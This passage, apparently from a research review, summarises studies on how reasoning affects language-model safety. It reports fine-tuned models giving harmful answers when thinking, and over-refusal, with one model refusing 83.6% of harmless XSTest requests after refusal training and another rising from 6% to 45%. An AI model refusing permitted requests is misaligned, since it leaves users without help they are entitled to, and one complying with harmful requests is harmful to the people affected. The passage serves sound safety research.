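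The effect of thinking may also depend on model size. In *SafeRBench* (2025), thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but made mid-sized ones safer. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examined two models after fine-tuning on reasoning. About 40% of their responses with thinking were harmful, compared with 2 to 4% of those without. The models themselves produced thinking for some requests and not others, so part of this gap may come from differences between those requests.

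Written reasoning seems more useful when the harm isn't obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information scattered through a long text. With texts of 64,000 tokens, raising reasoning effort increased the share of safe responses from 12% to 40% and then to 63%. A direct-answer model could therefore do well on a standard set of openly harmful requests and still miss harm it has to infer.

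These experiments all changed how much a model reasoned in use, but didn't train it to skip reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) comes closer by testing DirectRefusal, which fine-tunes a model on refusals with a fixed trace that contains no reasoning. After this training, Qwen3-0.6B refused 83.6% of the harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark. The paper's own method, which trains a model on safety reasoning that the model wrote itself, balanced safety and reasoning better, though the two methods also differ in their data and objectives. But training on safety reasoning doesn't prevent excessive refusals either. When Ri and colleagues applied the ThinkSafe method to Qwen3-8B, compliance with harmful requests fell from 87% to 31%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 6% to 45%.
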